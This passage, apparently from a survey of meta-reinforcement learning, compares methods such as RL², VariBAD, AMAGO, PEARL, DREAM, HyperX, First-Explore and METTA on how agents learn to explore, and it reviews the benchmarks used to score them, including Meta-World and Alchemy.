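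The difference affected behaviour when gathering information meant giving up reward. In one problem, one of ten machines pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh machine pays at most 1, but the size of its payout identifies the machine that pays 5. Pulling the eleventh machine first loses about 4.5 points on average compared with knowing the best machine from the start, while trying the ten machines in random order loses 18. The RL² agent learned to pull the eleventh machine first but didn't use the information consistently. Only the predicting agent learned the optimal policy. When Kuo and colleagues also trained the encoder on reward, its representation came no closer to the true belief, which supports the separation in VariBAD.

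*Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion on larger problems. Its agent, like RL², uses a GRU to read the history. At every step, a hypernetwork takes the GRU's output and generates all the weights of a small policy network, which maps the current state to an action. The agent is trained only on return during learning.

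This design is hard to train from a standard random initialisation, which performed much worse in Beck and colleagues' experiments. They instead set the weights of the hypernetwork's last layer to zero and gave it non-zero biases, so that at first it generates the same policy whatever the history. Training then gradually makes the policy depend on experience.

They compared this agent with four task-inference methods, including VariBAD with its own hypernetwork. They tuned every method over the same five learning rates, with three runs each. The recurrent hypernetwork learned fastest and scored highest in all three gridworlds. They designed one of these, which showed the goal only at the first step of each episode, to be hard for a memory trained on reward alone. The hypernetwork also had the highest return on three of four simulated walking robots, though its lead on one was small. On the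 fourth, which varies 65 physical parameters, two task-inference methods did slightly better.

A task in the video game Minecraft tested longer memory. The agent sees a red or green signal, passes through 16 rooms, and then has to turn left or right depending on the color. A correct turn earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 3. VariBAD with a hypernetwork learned to get through the rooms but didn't reliably remember the signal. The recurrent hypernetwork learned to adapt reliably within two episodes. In a gridworld, adding a task-inference term to the recurrent hypernetwork's training lowered the return at weights of both 10% and 50%.

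The evidence is weaker on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The recurrent hypernetwork succeeded on 17.2% of new tasks and VariBAD with a hypernetwork on 13.9%, but the results varied too much between runs to tell which was better. When Beck and colleagues repeated an earlier VariBAD experiment with three new random seeds, the scores were 3.3, 18.9 and 32.8.

Much of the advantage came from the architecture. A plain recurrent network was a weak baseline, but it improved when Beck and colleagues also fed the current state directly into the policy, bypassing the memory, and improved again with the hypernetwork. VariBAD's policy receives the state directly, unlike the plain RL² agent's, so some of VariBAD's reported lead over RL² may come from this difference and not from its belief.

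The two results are compatible. Kuo and colleagues didn't test a recurrent hypernetwork, so their experiments show only that a simpler network trained on reward alone failed to solve the problem with the eleventh machine. Beck and colleagues' tasks mostly give the agent useful feedback while it searches, whereas the eleventh machine requires the agent to give up reward first and connect the information to a later choice. Prediction seems most likely to help in tasks like the eleventh machine, but the evidence that it is necessary in general is weak.

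### Building the belief's structure into the memory

Unlike an ordinary recurrent memory, a belief doesn't depend on the order of the agent's observations, because Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities together. A robot that finds the first cabinet empty and then the second should believe the same as one that opened them in the opposite order. *SplAgger* (2024) accepts that training on reward alone has worked better in practice than task inference, and tests whether order-independent memories are still worth using with reward-only training. The results were mixed. Combining an order-independent part with an ordinary recurrent part made the agent less sensitive to design choices.

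Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, keep only the order-independent part. A network turns each step $x_i$ (state, action, reward and next state) into a vector, and the memory is the sum:

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}E_\psi(x_i)$$

A sum of vectors can act as a belief. Suppose each push of the pot gives an estimate μ of the friction with variance σ², and is represented by the vector (μ/σ², 1/σ²). Two pushes with estimates of 5 and 3, each with variance 1, add up to (8, 2). Dividing the first number by the second gives the combined estimate, 4, and the reciprocal of the second gives the combined variance, 1/2. In MATE, the network learns its own vectors from reward, so the method keeps the structure of a belief without a separate loss for learning one.

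Hwang and colleagues prove that such a memory is enough for the optimal policy when the hidden task stays fixed. Their proof needs a memory of 2nT + 1 numbers, where n is the size of the description of one step and T is the number of steps. For n=20 and T=200, that is 8,001 numbers. The sum grows over time, which destabilises training, so they add a learned offset to the memory and then rescale it to a fixed length. Without the offset, the memory would be the same after seeing something once as after seeing it twice.

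MATE matched a recurrent network and a transformer on simulated walking robots and did better than both on robot-arm tasks. In a long corridor where the agent has to fetch information at the start and use it at the end, MATE kept its performance up to 600 steps, while the recurrent network declined at that length. The corridor results are the best of only two runs.

### Transformer memories

Transformers, the networks behind language models, keep a record of every step and use a mechanism called attention to look up the relevant ones when choosing an action. A recurrent network instead has to select what to keep at each step, before it is clear what will matter later.

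Training transformers with reinforcement learning on long lifetimes was often unstable. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) made it work with several changes. Its agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. Earlier designs usually gave each its own memory network, but AMAGO trains both on a single transformer. It also learns off-policy, so it can reuse stored experience from earlier versions of the agent.

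AMAGO makes three further changes that matter for lifetime reward. Its transformer's context covers the whole lifetime by default. It trains with many discount factors at once and acts with one of at least 0.999. At 0.999, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its weight. Finally, Grigsby and colleagues modified the transformer to keep attention from fixing on a few steps so strongly that training breaks down.

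Grigsby and colleagues tested AMAGO on POPGym, a collection of small games that require memory. They rescaled the scores so that the worst earlier method in each game got 0 and the best got 1, and AMAGO averaged 0.95 over 39 games. In the nine games that depend most on recall, it averaged 0.999, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method, a GRU. Part of this gap could come from training, since the GRU had trained with a different algorithm, but when the researchers put a GRU inside AMAGO, they found that the transformer made the recall games easy. In a corridor test, AMAGO remembered a signal from the first step for 10,000 steps, the limit set by the researchers' graphics memory.

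Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to continue the learning histories of another algorithm, so it tends to learn at the speed recorded in those histories. AMAGO instead maximises return over the agent's lifetime directly. In a game where the agent searches a dark room for a key and then a door, Grigsby and colleagues found that Algorithm Distillation took several thousand more steps than AMAGO to reach its final performance.

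A longer context doesn't always help. On a set of robot-arm tasks, Grigsby and colleagues found that agents did about equally well in training at every context length, but those with the longest contexts succeeded slightly less often on new tasks. They suggest that a long context encourages overfitting when the training tasks are too alike.

#### Tasks with different reward scales

Differences in the scale of returns also cause problems when a transformer agent trains on very different tasks. If one task has returns around 10 and another around 1,000, a critic that is wrong by 10% on each has squared errors of 1 and 10,000, so training mostly improves the second task. A designer could rescale the rewards of each task, but that requires a label for each task.

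In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) solve this without labels. Their critic predicts returns by choosing between bins that cover the possible range on a compressed scale, so the same relative error produces a similar loss in every task. Their actor learns to imitate only those of the agent's past actions that the critic rates above the current policy's average. It weights these actions equally, so the scale of the returns doesn't affect its loss. They report large improvements over the usual losses on mixtures of tasks, including robot-arm tasks and video games.

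#### The cost of remembering everything

At step t, a transformer looks back over t records, so the total work grows with the square of the lifetime. Over 1,000 steps that comes to about 500,000 look-ups, compared with 1,000 updates for a recurrent memory. Hwang and colleagues compare the three kinds of memory like this:

| Memory | Work over a lifetime of T steps | Can training process all steps in parallel? |
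|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Grows with T² | Yes |
| Recurrent network | Grows with T | No |
| MATE | Grows with T | Yes |

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by splitting the memory in two. Within an episode, the memory is a small model. At every environment step, this model takes a small gradient step to predict one learned summary of the latest observation from another, and the agent then queries the updated model. At the end of the episode, the agent stores a single summary vector and resets the small model. In later episodes, it uses attention only over these stored vectors. With ten episodes of 500 steps, it attends to at most nine vectors instead of thousands of records.

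METTA (memory-enhanced test-time adaptation) updates a small model at test time, and this update uses no reward signal of its own. Meta-training with ordinary reinforcement learning on whole lifetimes determines the small model's starting weights, the summaries it learns from and the size of its steps. METTA therefore follows the same plan as RL², with a richer hidden state. It succeeded more than 50% of the time on Meta-World tasks from families it had not trained on. In mazes that give reward only at the goal, Najar and colleagues found that it kept moving into new areas from one episode to the next and repeated fewer of its earlier routes than two transformer agents did.

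## What goes wrong when exploration is trained or scored separately?

RL², VariBAD and their successors train one policy to maximize all the reward it collects over its lifetime. Many other methods separate exploring from exploiting by giving the agent exploration episodes whose reward isn't counted, training a second policy that only explores, or both. This can make training much easier, but the agent may lose a lot of reward while it explores.

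### Practising first and updating later

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) looks for starting weights that one ordinary learning step can turn into a good policy. On a new task, the agent plays several whole episodes with its starting weights θ and then takes a gradient step of size α:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[G(\tau)\big]$$

Meta-training adjusts θ so that the updated policy, with weights θ', earns a high return in new episodes. The reward from the practice episodes sets the direction of the update from θ to θ', but the objective doesn't include it.

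Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, tested MAML on simulated robots that had to run at an unknown speed or in an unknown direction. The agent collected 20 episodes of 200 steps before each update, or 40 episodes for a four-legged robot with an unknown direction, so its policy couldn't adjust to the task during those 4,000 or 8,000 steps. After two or three updates the robots ran well, and they adapted much faster than robots with ordinary pre-training. The agent can also keep learning for as long as it has new data, since each update is a standard gradient update.

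MAML gives the starting policy no credit for collecting useful data. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, added that credit in a version called E-MAML. Writing τ̄ for the practice episodes and τ for the episodes after the update, its gradient is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau)\;+\;G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta}(\bar\tau)\Big]$$

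MAML uses only the first term. The second term makes practice actions more likely when the later return is high, whatever reward the practice earned. Stadie and colleagues expected this to make agents explore more, but they left open whether that explains the results. On Krazy World, a gridworld where tile colours change meaning between tasks, E-MAML and MAML reached similar final scores, but E-MAML reached them sooner.

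### Guessing the task for a whole episode

PEARL, from Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, keeps a belief over a short vector z that describes the task. On a new task it repeats three steps:

1. Draw one z from the belief. Before the agent has any data, this is a draw from the prior.
2. Act for a whole episode with the policy π(a | s, z).
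3. Add the episode's transitions to the context c and update the belief.

The update multiplies together one normal distribution Ψ for each transition, which a network computes:

$$q_\phi(z\mid c_{1:N})\;\propto\;\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Psi_\phi(z\mid c_n)$$

PEARL does posterior sampling with a learned belief. Its main advantage is in meta-training, where the policy treats z as part of the state and can therefore learn from a large store of old experience. On six simulated robot problems, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less experience than earlier methods. Hoppmann and Scholz call it a landmark method and a common benchmark.

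Early reward suffers because the agent commits to each guess about the task for an entire episode, and more training doesn't fix this. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) calculated what PEARL, which uses posterior sampling, would earn with a perfect belief and a perfect policy for every task in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. In one gridworld, four coloured buses lead to four different goals, and a map shows which bus goes where. Even then, the agent never reads the map, so its return stays below the optimum.

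### Setting early rewards to zero

Stadie and colleagues also proposed E-RL², which keeps RL²'s network but ignores the reward of the first K episodes in the training return. The return from step i becomes

$$R_i=\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{j}\,r_j\,\chi_j$$

where χⱼ is 0 if step j falls in an exploration episode and 1 otherwise. The network still receives the early rewards as inputs, so it can use them to work out the task. It just isn't penalised for low ones.

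On Krazy World, ordinary RL² agents tended to find one goal square and then stop exploring, while E-RL² had the best final score. But Stadie and colleagues gave each recurrent agent three exploratory episodes and reported scores only for the fourth and fifth. Krazy World contains squares that kill the agent, so an agent could die in each of the first three episodes without those deaths counting in its reported score.

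Zeroing rewards also removes information from training. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that it makes reward sparser, although it can help when pursuing immediate reward prevents useful exploration. Norman and Clune add that the learning algorithm then has to determine which of several unrewarded episodes led to a later success. K, the number of exploration episodes, is also fixed before training, so it is the same for easy and hard tasks.

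Leaving practice episodes unscored doesn't guarantee a good final policy. E-RL² sets the reward from practice episodes to zero during training. On versions of Meta-World's robot-arm tasks that give reward only for success, it reached a target position in 28% of tests and pushed an object to its goal in 7%, measured in the tenth episode. VariBAD, trained on the reward of its first two episodes, succeeded in 100% of tests on both tasks in its first episode. Zintgraf and colleagues made this comparison in the HyperX paper, but took the E-RL² figures from another group's experiments. The training setups differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the zeroed rewards.

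### When exploring and exploiting depend on each other

Even when exploring doesn't lower its score, an agent has trouble learning to explore and exploit at the same time. Liu and colleagues describe a robot chef that has a reason to look for ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but can learn to cook only if it can already find them.

They show how this slows learning in a small problem with two episodes. In the first episode, which isn't scored, the agent takes one action. One of the available actions reveals the task and the others reveal nothing. In the second episode, one action gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and the task determines which one gives the reward. With eight actions, an untrained agent that picks at random gets 1/8 on average, whether or not it has seen the task. Training therefore doesn't favor the revealing action, so the agent seldom takes it and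 has few chances to learn how to use what it reveals.

Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, breaks this circular dependency by using a label for each training task, such as a serial number for each practice kitchen. It trains the two skills on different objectives.

To learn to exploit, the agent doesn't have to explore at all. An encoder turns the label μ into a vector z, and a policy acts on z. Training maximises

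$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(z;\mu)\big]-\lambda\,I(z;\mu)$$

where V is the return of that policy and I measures how much z reveals about the label. The penalty on I makes the encoder drop facts that don't help the policy. In a kitchen, z would keep the location of the ingredients and lose the colour of the walls.

A separate exploration policy then learns to recover z from experience. Its reward at each step is

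$$r^{\text{exp}}_t=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_{:t})\Big]-c$$

where q is a decoder that predicts z from what the agent has seen so far, and c is a small charge per step. In the kitchen with four cabinets, suppose z simply names the cabinet that holds the pot. Opening an empty cabinet raises the probability of the right one from 1/4 to 1/3, which earns log(4/3) ≈ 0.29. Finding the pot in the next cabinet earns log 3 ≈ 1.10. Studying the wall decorations earns nothing and costs c. None of this depends on whether the robot can cook yet. At test time there is no label, so the exploiting policy uses the decoder's prediction of z instead.

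Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on a cooking gridworld with three fridges. Each fridge held one of four ingredients, which gave 64 possible kitchens, and the agent had to put two ingredients in a pot in the right order. After one unscored exploration episode, DREAM's return was close to optimal, both in the training kitchens and in a held-out one. E-RL² checked the fridges only some of the time, and its return was 3.8 times lower, barely better than with no exploration. In a 3D world where the agent had to walk around a barrier to read a sign, only DREAM learned to do so. The agents that learned to explore and exploit together avoided every object, because touching the wrong one lost a point, and their return was close to 0.

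These are strong results, but DREAM needs a label that recurs during training. Norman and Clune point out that it may fail if every training task is new, because the encoder can learn what a label means only if the label appears repeatedly. Zintgraf and colleagues note that DREAM can still fail if rewards are so rare that the agent never learns which facts matter.

### What the separation costs

Liu and colleagues prove that, with a long enough exploration episode, the best solution to DREAM's two objectives also earns the highest possible return in the episodes that follow. The proof covers only those later episodes. In the bus gridworld, the agent loses 0.1 points per step until it reaches the goal, so it loses 2 points in a 20-step exploration episode if it never gets there. DREAM's score leaves out this loss, which is twice the reward for reaching a goal.

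The table shows what different approaches would lose over 25 dinners in the four-cabinet kitchen, assuming everything works perfectly after exploration ends.

| Robot | All 25 dinners | Last five dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Searches without memory for 20 dinners, then makes one perfect update (as in MAML) | 165 | 45 |
| Checks one guessed cabinet each evening until a guess is right (as in PEARL) | 210 | 45 |
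| Spends the first evening only on finding the pot (as in DREAM) | 213.5 | 45 |
| Finds the pot and cooks with it the same evening | 223.5 | 45 |
| Oracle | 225 | 45 |

A score that covers only the last five dinners can't distinguish between these robots. The robot that only explores on its first evening finds the pot as quickly as the Bayes-optimal one, but it has no reason to serve dinner that evening, so it loses 10 points.

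### How lifetime reward can teach an agent not to explore

Training one policy on all the reward seems a natural response to these losses, but it makes the circular dependence more harmful. An agent that can't yet use what it finds also loses reward by exploring, so it learns not to explore, like the half-trained robot with the jars.

Each maze in Norman and Clune's Ray Maze has three targets. The agent can see them, but not whether they are good. Each has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1, and the agent can touch only one per episode, over four episodes. A first visit therefore loses 0.4 points on average, but it has a 30% chance of finding a target that will give a point in each of the other three episodes. Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent goes back to a good target more than 44% of the time. An agent that goes back less often does best by touching nothing,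 while a perfect agent averages 0.64 points over the four episodes.

First-Explore avoids the threshold by training two policies. On each training task, the exploring policy plays an episode, and the exploiting policy then plays one with all the exploration so far in its context. Each policy learns to imitate its own successful episodes. An exploiting episode succeeds if it matches or beats the best return so far on the task. An exploring episode succeeds if the exploiting policy then sets a new best, so low reward during exploration doesn't count against the exploring policy.

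After training, Norman and Clune combine the two policies for a lifetime of n episodes:

$$\pi_i=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{explore}} & \text{if } i\le k\\ \pi_{\text{exploit}} & \text{if } i>k\end{cases}$$

First-Explore tests different values of k on new tasks and keeps the one with the highest total reward over all n episodes. Unlike E-RL², it doesn't need retraining for each candidate k.

In the dark gridworld, agents had ten episodes of nine steps each on a 9 by 9 grid with eight hidden rewards. The scores below are total reward, averaged over five training runs.

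| Method | Rewards between −4 and 2 | Rewards between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| VariBAD | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| RL² | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| HyperX | −0.2 | 7.5 |

When visiting a new location lost a point on average, RL² and VariBAD learned to barely move. The same problem appeared with a milder penalty. With a lowest reward of about −2.8, slightly more than one return visit makes up for the initial loss from visiting a new location, yet First-Explore scored 4.4 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. Results were similar in Ray Maze, where First-Explore averaged 0.47 points and HyperX 0.07, while RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly 0 in all five runs.

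First-Explore also scored higher where exploring didn't require giving up reward. It uses a transformer and its own training algorithm, so not all of its lead can come from separating exploration from exploitation. The slot machines with one safe option give a cleaner estimate. When the safe machine gave a reward of 0, First-Explore led RL² by 128.4 to 117.9. When it gave 0.5, the lead was almost seven times as large, even though Norman and Clune had tuned RL² separately for each version. Most of the larger gap therefore seems to come from the need to give up reward to explore.

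The exploring policy learns to help only the next exploiting episode, so it doesn't plan several exploration episodes together. Norman and Clune compare this to surveying a plain on foot over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as any other route, but on later days the surveyor has to cross that ground again to reach new areas. Covering one quarter of the plain each day avoids this.

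### Bonuses that fade out

HyperX, by Zintgraf and colleagues, keeps a single policy and the full lifetime reward. It deals with the problem by improving meta-exploration, the search for good exploration strategies during meta-training.

In the Treasure Mountain task, the treasure is somewhere on a circle, and the agent has 100 steps to find it. It can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb a mountain in the middle to see where the treasure is. The agent loses up to half a point more per step when climbing than when walking elsewhere. But reaching the treasure one step sooner gains it about 15 points, because it earns 10 points per step there and loses about 5 per step elsewhere. The climb is clearly worthwhile once the agent has learned to use the view, but until then the agent only loses points by climbing.

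HyperX builds on VariBAD and adds two bonuses to the reward during meta-training:

$$r_t+\lambda_h\,\big\|f(s_t,b_t)-g(s_t,b_t)\big\|^2+\lambda_e\,\big(-\log p(r_t,s_t\mid b_t)\big)$$

- The first bonus rewards new hyper-states, which are combinations of a state s and a belief b. The network g has fixed random weights, and f learns to copy its output on every hyper-state the agent visits. Their outputs differ most on unfamiliar combinations.
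- The second bonus is the error of VariBAD's decoder when it predicts the latest reward and state (written here in simplified form). It draws the agent to places where its belief is still poor, which matters early in training, when the beliefs contain little information and the first bonus can't distinguish them.

The weights λ_h and λ_e shrink to zero over meta-training, so by the end the agent optimises only return during learning.

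VariBAD learned to walk around the circle in all ten training runs, while HyperX learned to climb the mountain in all ten. HyperX learned to climb in seven of ten runs with only the prediction-error bonus, and in none with only the novelty bonus.

Another task shows why a novelty bonus has to cover the agent's belief as well as the state. Three rooms hold three hidden goals worth 1, 10 and 100 points per step. The 100-point goal is in the middle room, but it gives reward only after the agent has visited the other two in order. VariBAD found the first goal and stayed there. VariBAD with a bonus for new states reached the second, but had no incentive to return to the middle room because it had already explored it. HyperX returned because the room still counted as novel when combined with a new belief, and it was the only method to reach the third goal.

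The largest difference came from a simulated running robot that had to work out whether to go forwards or backwards. It had 200 steps and received no information until it was more than 5 units from its starting point. HyperX scored 819.6 on average, while six other methods, including RL², VariBAD and PEARL, scored between −1.1 and −0.1. Zintgraf and colleagues also gave an agent the exact belief about the direction, so it had nothing to infer. It still scored −3.0 without a bonus, but 824 with the hyper-state bonus. The difficulty was therefore in finding the right strategy during training rather than in inferring the task.

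HyperX, which gives the agent a temporary exploration bonus, scored poorly in Norman and Clune's experiments. In the dark gridworld, the agent moved around more than RL² and VariBAD did, but mostly over locations it had already visited, and it never learned to go back for the good rewards. As the bonus faded, the agent learned to stand still. Training ten times as long gave the same result. A fading bonus probably helps only if the agent learns to use what it finds before the bonus disappears, because after that it has no incentive to explore unless exploring raises its return.

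### Training on one reward and scoring on another

HyperX adds a novelty bonus to its training reward, but its test score counts only the task's own reward, from the first step. The bonus can therefore affect the score only through the policy that training finds. First-Explore separates training from scoring further, because neither of its policies trains on lifetime reward, although its score still reflects the reward lost while exploring.

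Permanent changes to the training reward are riskier because they can change which policy is best. For example, with the two unlabelled jars, training that ignores the first dinner, as in E-RL², teaches the robot to open one even when its stay is too short to make up for the risk. A bonus that fades to zero avoids this problem because the final stage of training uses the same reward as the test.

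Methods designed for free exploration can also be useful when every reward counts. MetaCURE, which Jin Zhang and colleagues designed for agents with free exploration episodes, gives the agent a training bonus for gaining information about the task. Zintgraf and colleagues added this bonus to VariBAD on the running-robot task and scored the agent from its first step. With this bonus alone, the robot went only far enough to learn the right direction and scored −0.3. With the hyper-state bonus as well, it scored 811.

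## Which benchmarks measure this, and do they require exploration?

Zintgraf and colleagues made a standard benchmark harder by removing the reward that the running robot normally receives at every step, so the robot got no information until it was 5 units from its starting point. In the standard version, the robot can tell from its reward almost at once whether to run forwards or backwards, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can explore.

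Researchers compare most methods on a handful of benchmarks, which differ in what the agent has to find out and in whether its early mistakes count toward its score. The table below uses "episode" for one run and "lifetime" for the agent's entire time on a task, even where a benchmark's papers use other terms.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to find out | Lifetime at test time | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
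| HalfCheetahDir, HalfCheetahVel | Which way, or how fast, to run | A few episodes of 100 or 200 steps | Return in each episode |
| Meta-World ML1 | Where the goal is | Often 10 or more episodes | Success rate |
| Meta-World ML10, ML45 | What kind of job it has, and in some versions where the goal is | Often 10 or more episodes | Success rate |
| Alchemy | What each potion does | 10 episodes of 60 seconds | Total reward |
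| XLand-MiniGrid | The goal and the rules of the world | 25 episodes | Total reward, on average and at the 20th percentile of tasks |

### Simulated running robots

The locomotion tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent controls the joints of a simulated body, such as a two-legged "half-cheetah" or a four-legged "ant". HalfCheetahDir contains only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards. In HalfCheetahVel the robot has to run at a target speed. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) draws the target at random between 0 and 3 and uses the reward

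$$r_t=-\,|v_t-v_{\text{goal}}|-0.05\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

where $v_t$ is the robot's current speed and $a_t$ is its action. The second term is a small charge for effort.

The robot can work out the target from its rewards, because it knows its speed and its action. Suppose the target is 1.8 and the robot is standing still, with an action penalty of 0.05. Its reward is −1.85, which is enough to determine the target. If it were running at speed 1, the reward would be −0.85 and the target could be either 0.2 or 1.8, but a second reward at a slightly different speed would show which. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the robot has to accelerate from rest anyway, so it loses almost no return by finding out the target. In HalfCheetahDir, one step in either direction is enough to identify the task.

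Zintgraf and colleagues compared VariBAD with other methods on both half-cheetah benchmarks, an ant that has to run forwards or backwards, and a walking robot with randomised physics. They plotted the average return in each of the first five episodes on a new task. Only RL² and VariBAD adapted within the first episode, and VariBAD performed close to an oracle from the start. PEARL, which acts on one guess about the task for a whole episode, performed well only from the third episode. E-MAML and ProMP, which adapt by gradient steps, needed much more experience.

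By the fifth episode, PEARL slightly outperformed the oracle, so reporting only that episode would have ranked these methods differently. PEARL could beat the oracle because the oracle was itself a trained network. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that PEARL benefited from a stronger learning algorithm than the one they used to train the oracle.

The first-episode comparison separates agents that adapt during an episode from those that wait until the next one, but it is much less useful for telling careful explorers from careless ones. On the 5 by 5 grid with a hidden goal, even the best possible agent scores far below the oracle in its first episode. On the running robots there is hardly any such gap, so better exploration can improve the return very little.

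Liu and colleagues point out that HalfCheetahVel and Meta-World were not designed to test exploration. Neither has distractions or informative objects, such as a map the agent could choose to read. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) calls the half-cheetah benchmarks simplistic because the best policies for their tasks are so similar. Its more elaborate policy network did about as well on them as a standard one.

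The locomotion tasks are still popular. Hwang and colleagues used four of them in 2026, two that vary the reward and two that vary the physics. Najar and colleagues tested METTA on HalfCheetahVel, where its return was high from the first episode and stayed level afterwards.

The same bodies make a harder test when the reward is sparse. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* also has an ant that must find a goal somewhere on a semicircle. A standard algorithm never reached the goal with the sparse reward, so the researchers had to collect their training data with a reward that guided the ant towards the goal.

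### Robot arms in Meta-World

Meta-World consists of 50 kinds of task for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up an object and placing it somewhere else. Every task has the same format for observations and actions, so one network can control the arm in all of them. Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning mostly use three sets of tasks:

- ML1 uses a single kind of task, such as pushing. In the version that *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) describes, the agent trains on 50 combinations of object and goal positions and faces 50 new ones in the test.
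- ML10 has ten kinds of task for training and five others for testing. The test tasks resemble the training tasks but need new operations. For example, *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) mentions opening a drawer after training on closing one.
- ML45 has 45 kinds of task for training and five others for testing.

The usual score on Meta-World is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot arm completes the task. An arm that succeeds after 50 steps scores the same as one that succeeds after 450. Evaluations often leave out the early episodes too. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) scored each agent only after it had adapted to a test task for ten episodes, which is K=10 in Beck and colleagues' notation.

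The reward that guides the arm also makes exploring easier. On two reaching tasks, *MetaCURE* (2020) instead rewarded the arm only when it succeeded. PEARL was the only existing method in the comparison that could solve these tasks at all, and its success rate was well below MetaCURE's.

ML1 was a hard benchmark until 2021, when Zintgraf and colleagues published the journal version of VariBAD, the first method to fully solve two of the three ML1 tasks. ML10 and ML45 have been much harder.

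#### Two sets of rewards under one name

Many published Meta-World scores can't be compared with each other because, as McLean and colleagues found, the original reward functions were replaced at some point without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the original reward per step ranged from slightly below 0 to about 1,200, while the new one ranges from 0 to 10.

The mix-up between the original and new rewards most clearly affected results for multi-task agents, which are given the task's identity. A 2024 paper reported success rates of 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for an older method, Soft Modularization, on the same ten tasks. But the 71.8% matches Soft Modularization's score with the original rewards. MOORE's lead disappeared when McLean and colleagues trained both methods with the new rewards, with Soft Modularization scoring 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%.

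Among meta-reinforcement learning methods, MAML did about equally well with the original and new rewards, while RL² did much worse with the original ones. McLean and colleagues suggest this is because RL² takes the raw reward as an input, and the large values of the original rewards make training unstable. With the new rewards, they found no statistical difference between RL² and MAML on ML10 or ML45, and neither did very well. Their release of the benchmark includes both sets of rewards, so researchers can choose one and state which they used.

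#### METTA on new kinds of task

Najar and colleagues reported in October 2026 that METTA had a success rate of more than 50% on the test tasks of both ML10 and ML45, which are new kinds of task. METTA led the other methods by as much as about 40 percentage points. Lifetimes had five episodes in training and 25 in testing. They ran the other methods with the default settings from each method's published code, so some of the lead may come from differences in tuning.

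It is harder to say how much of this success depends on exploration, because an agent that can see the goal has much less to find out. McLean and colleagues say that Meta-World hides the goal position from meta-reinforcement learning agents. But Najar and colleagues hide it only in ML1 and show it in ML10 and ML45, which they describe as the standard convention. They also allow object and goal positions to change between episodes in ML10 and ML45, so the main thing the agent can carry over is what kind of task it has.

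Najar and colleagues' own experiments support this reading. When they switched off the step-by-step updates to METTA's memory, test performance on ML10 hardly changed. On ML1's pushing task, where the goal is hidden, success in the first episode was much lower without the updates. It improved over later episodes but was still below the full method's after 25. The agent does learn something at test time even on ML10, since success on the test tasks stayed at around 30% without its memory of earlier episodes.

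#### A maze with a single reward

In Najar and colleagues' other benchmark, a sparse version of PointMaze, the agent has far more to find out. It moves through a 7 by 7 maze and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. The shortest route is at least 10 steps long. A lifetime has ten episodes of up to 500 steps, and the 24 test tasks have different start and goal positions from the 100 training tasks. METTA had a much higher success rate than the other methods. Switching off its step-by-step updates caused a large drop here.

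The next table compares METTA's exploration with that of two transformer agents, TrMRL and ECET. Overlap is the number of cells an agent visits in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number it visits in at least one of them.

| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |
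| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |

TrMRL visited the same cells in every episode, including those in which it had failed. This is clearly bad exploration, but lower overlap isn't always better. Suppose an ideal agent visits 20 cells in the first episode before it finds the goal, then takes a direct route through 10 of them in the other nine. Its overlap is 0.5 for the first pair of episodes and 1 for the other eight, an average of 0.94, which is the same as ECET's. The number of steps is closer to return during learning because it includes the time the agent loses in every episode. METTA also has a clear advantage on that measure.

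### Alchemy and its hidden chemistry

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) argued in *Alchemy* that the hidden part of MuJoCo and Meta-World tasks is a single fact, such as the goal's location, which an agent can find without a strategy. They built a 3D video game with much more to discover. The agent stands at a table with a cauldron, three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, as well as its value, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent collects these points by dropping the stone into the cauldron.

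The chemistry is the set of rules for what each potion does to each stone. It stays the same for a lifetime of ten episodes and changes for the next, with 167,424 possible versions. Some regularities hold in every version. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so an agent that learned this in meta-training would know what the green potion does after trying the red one.

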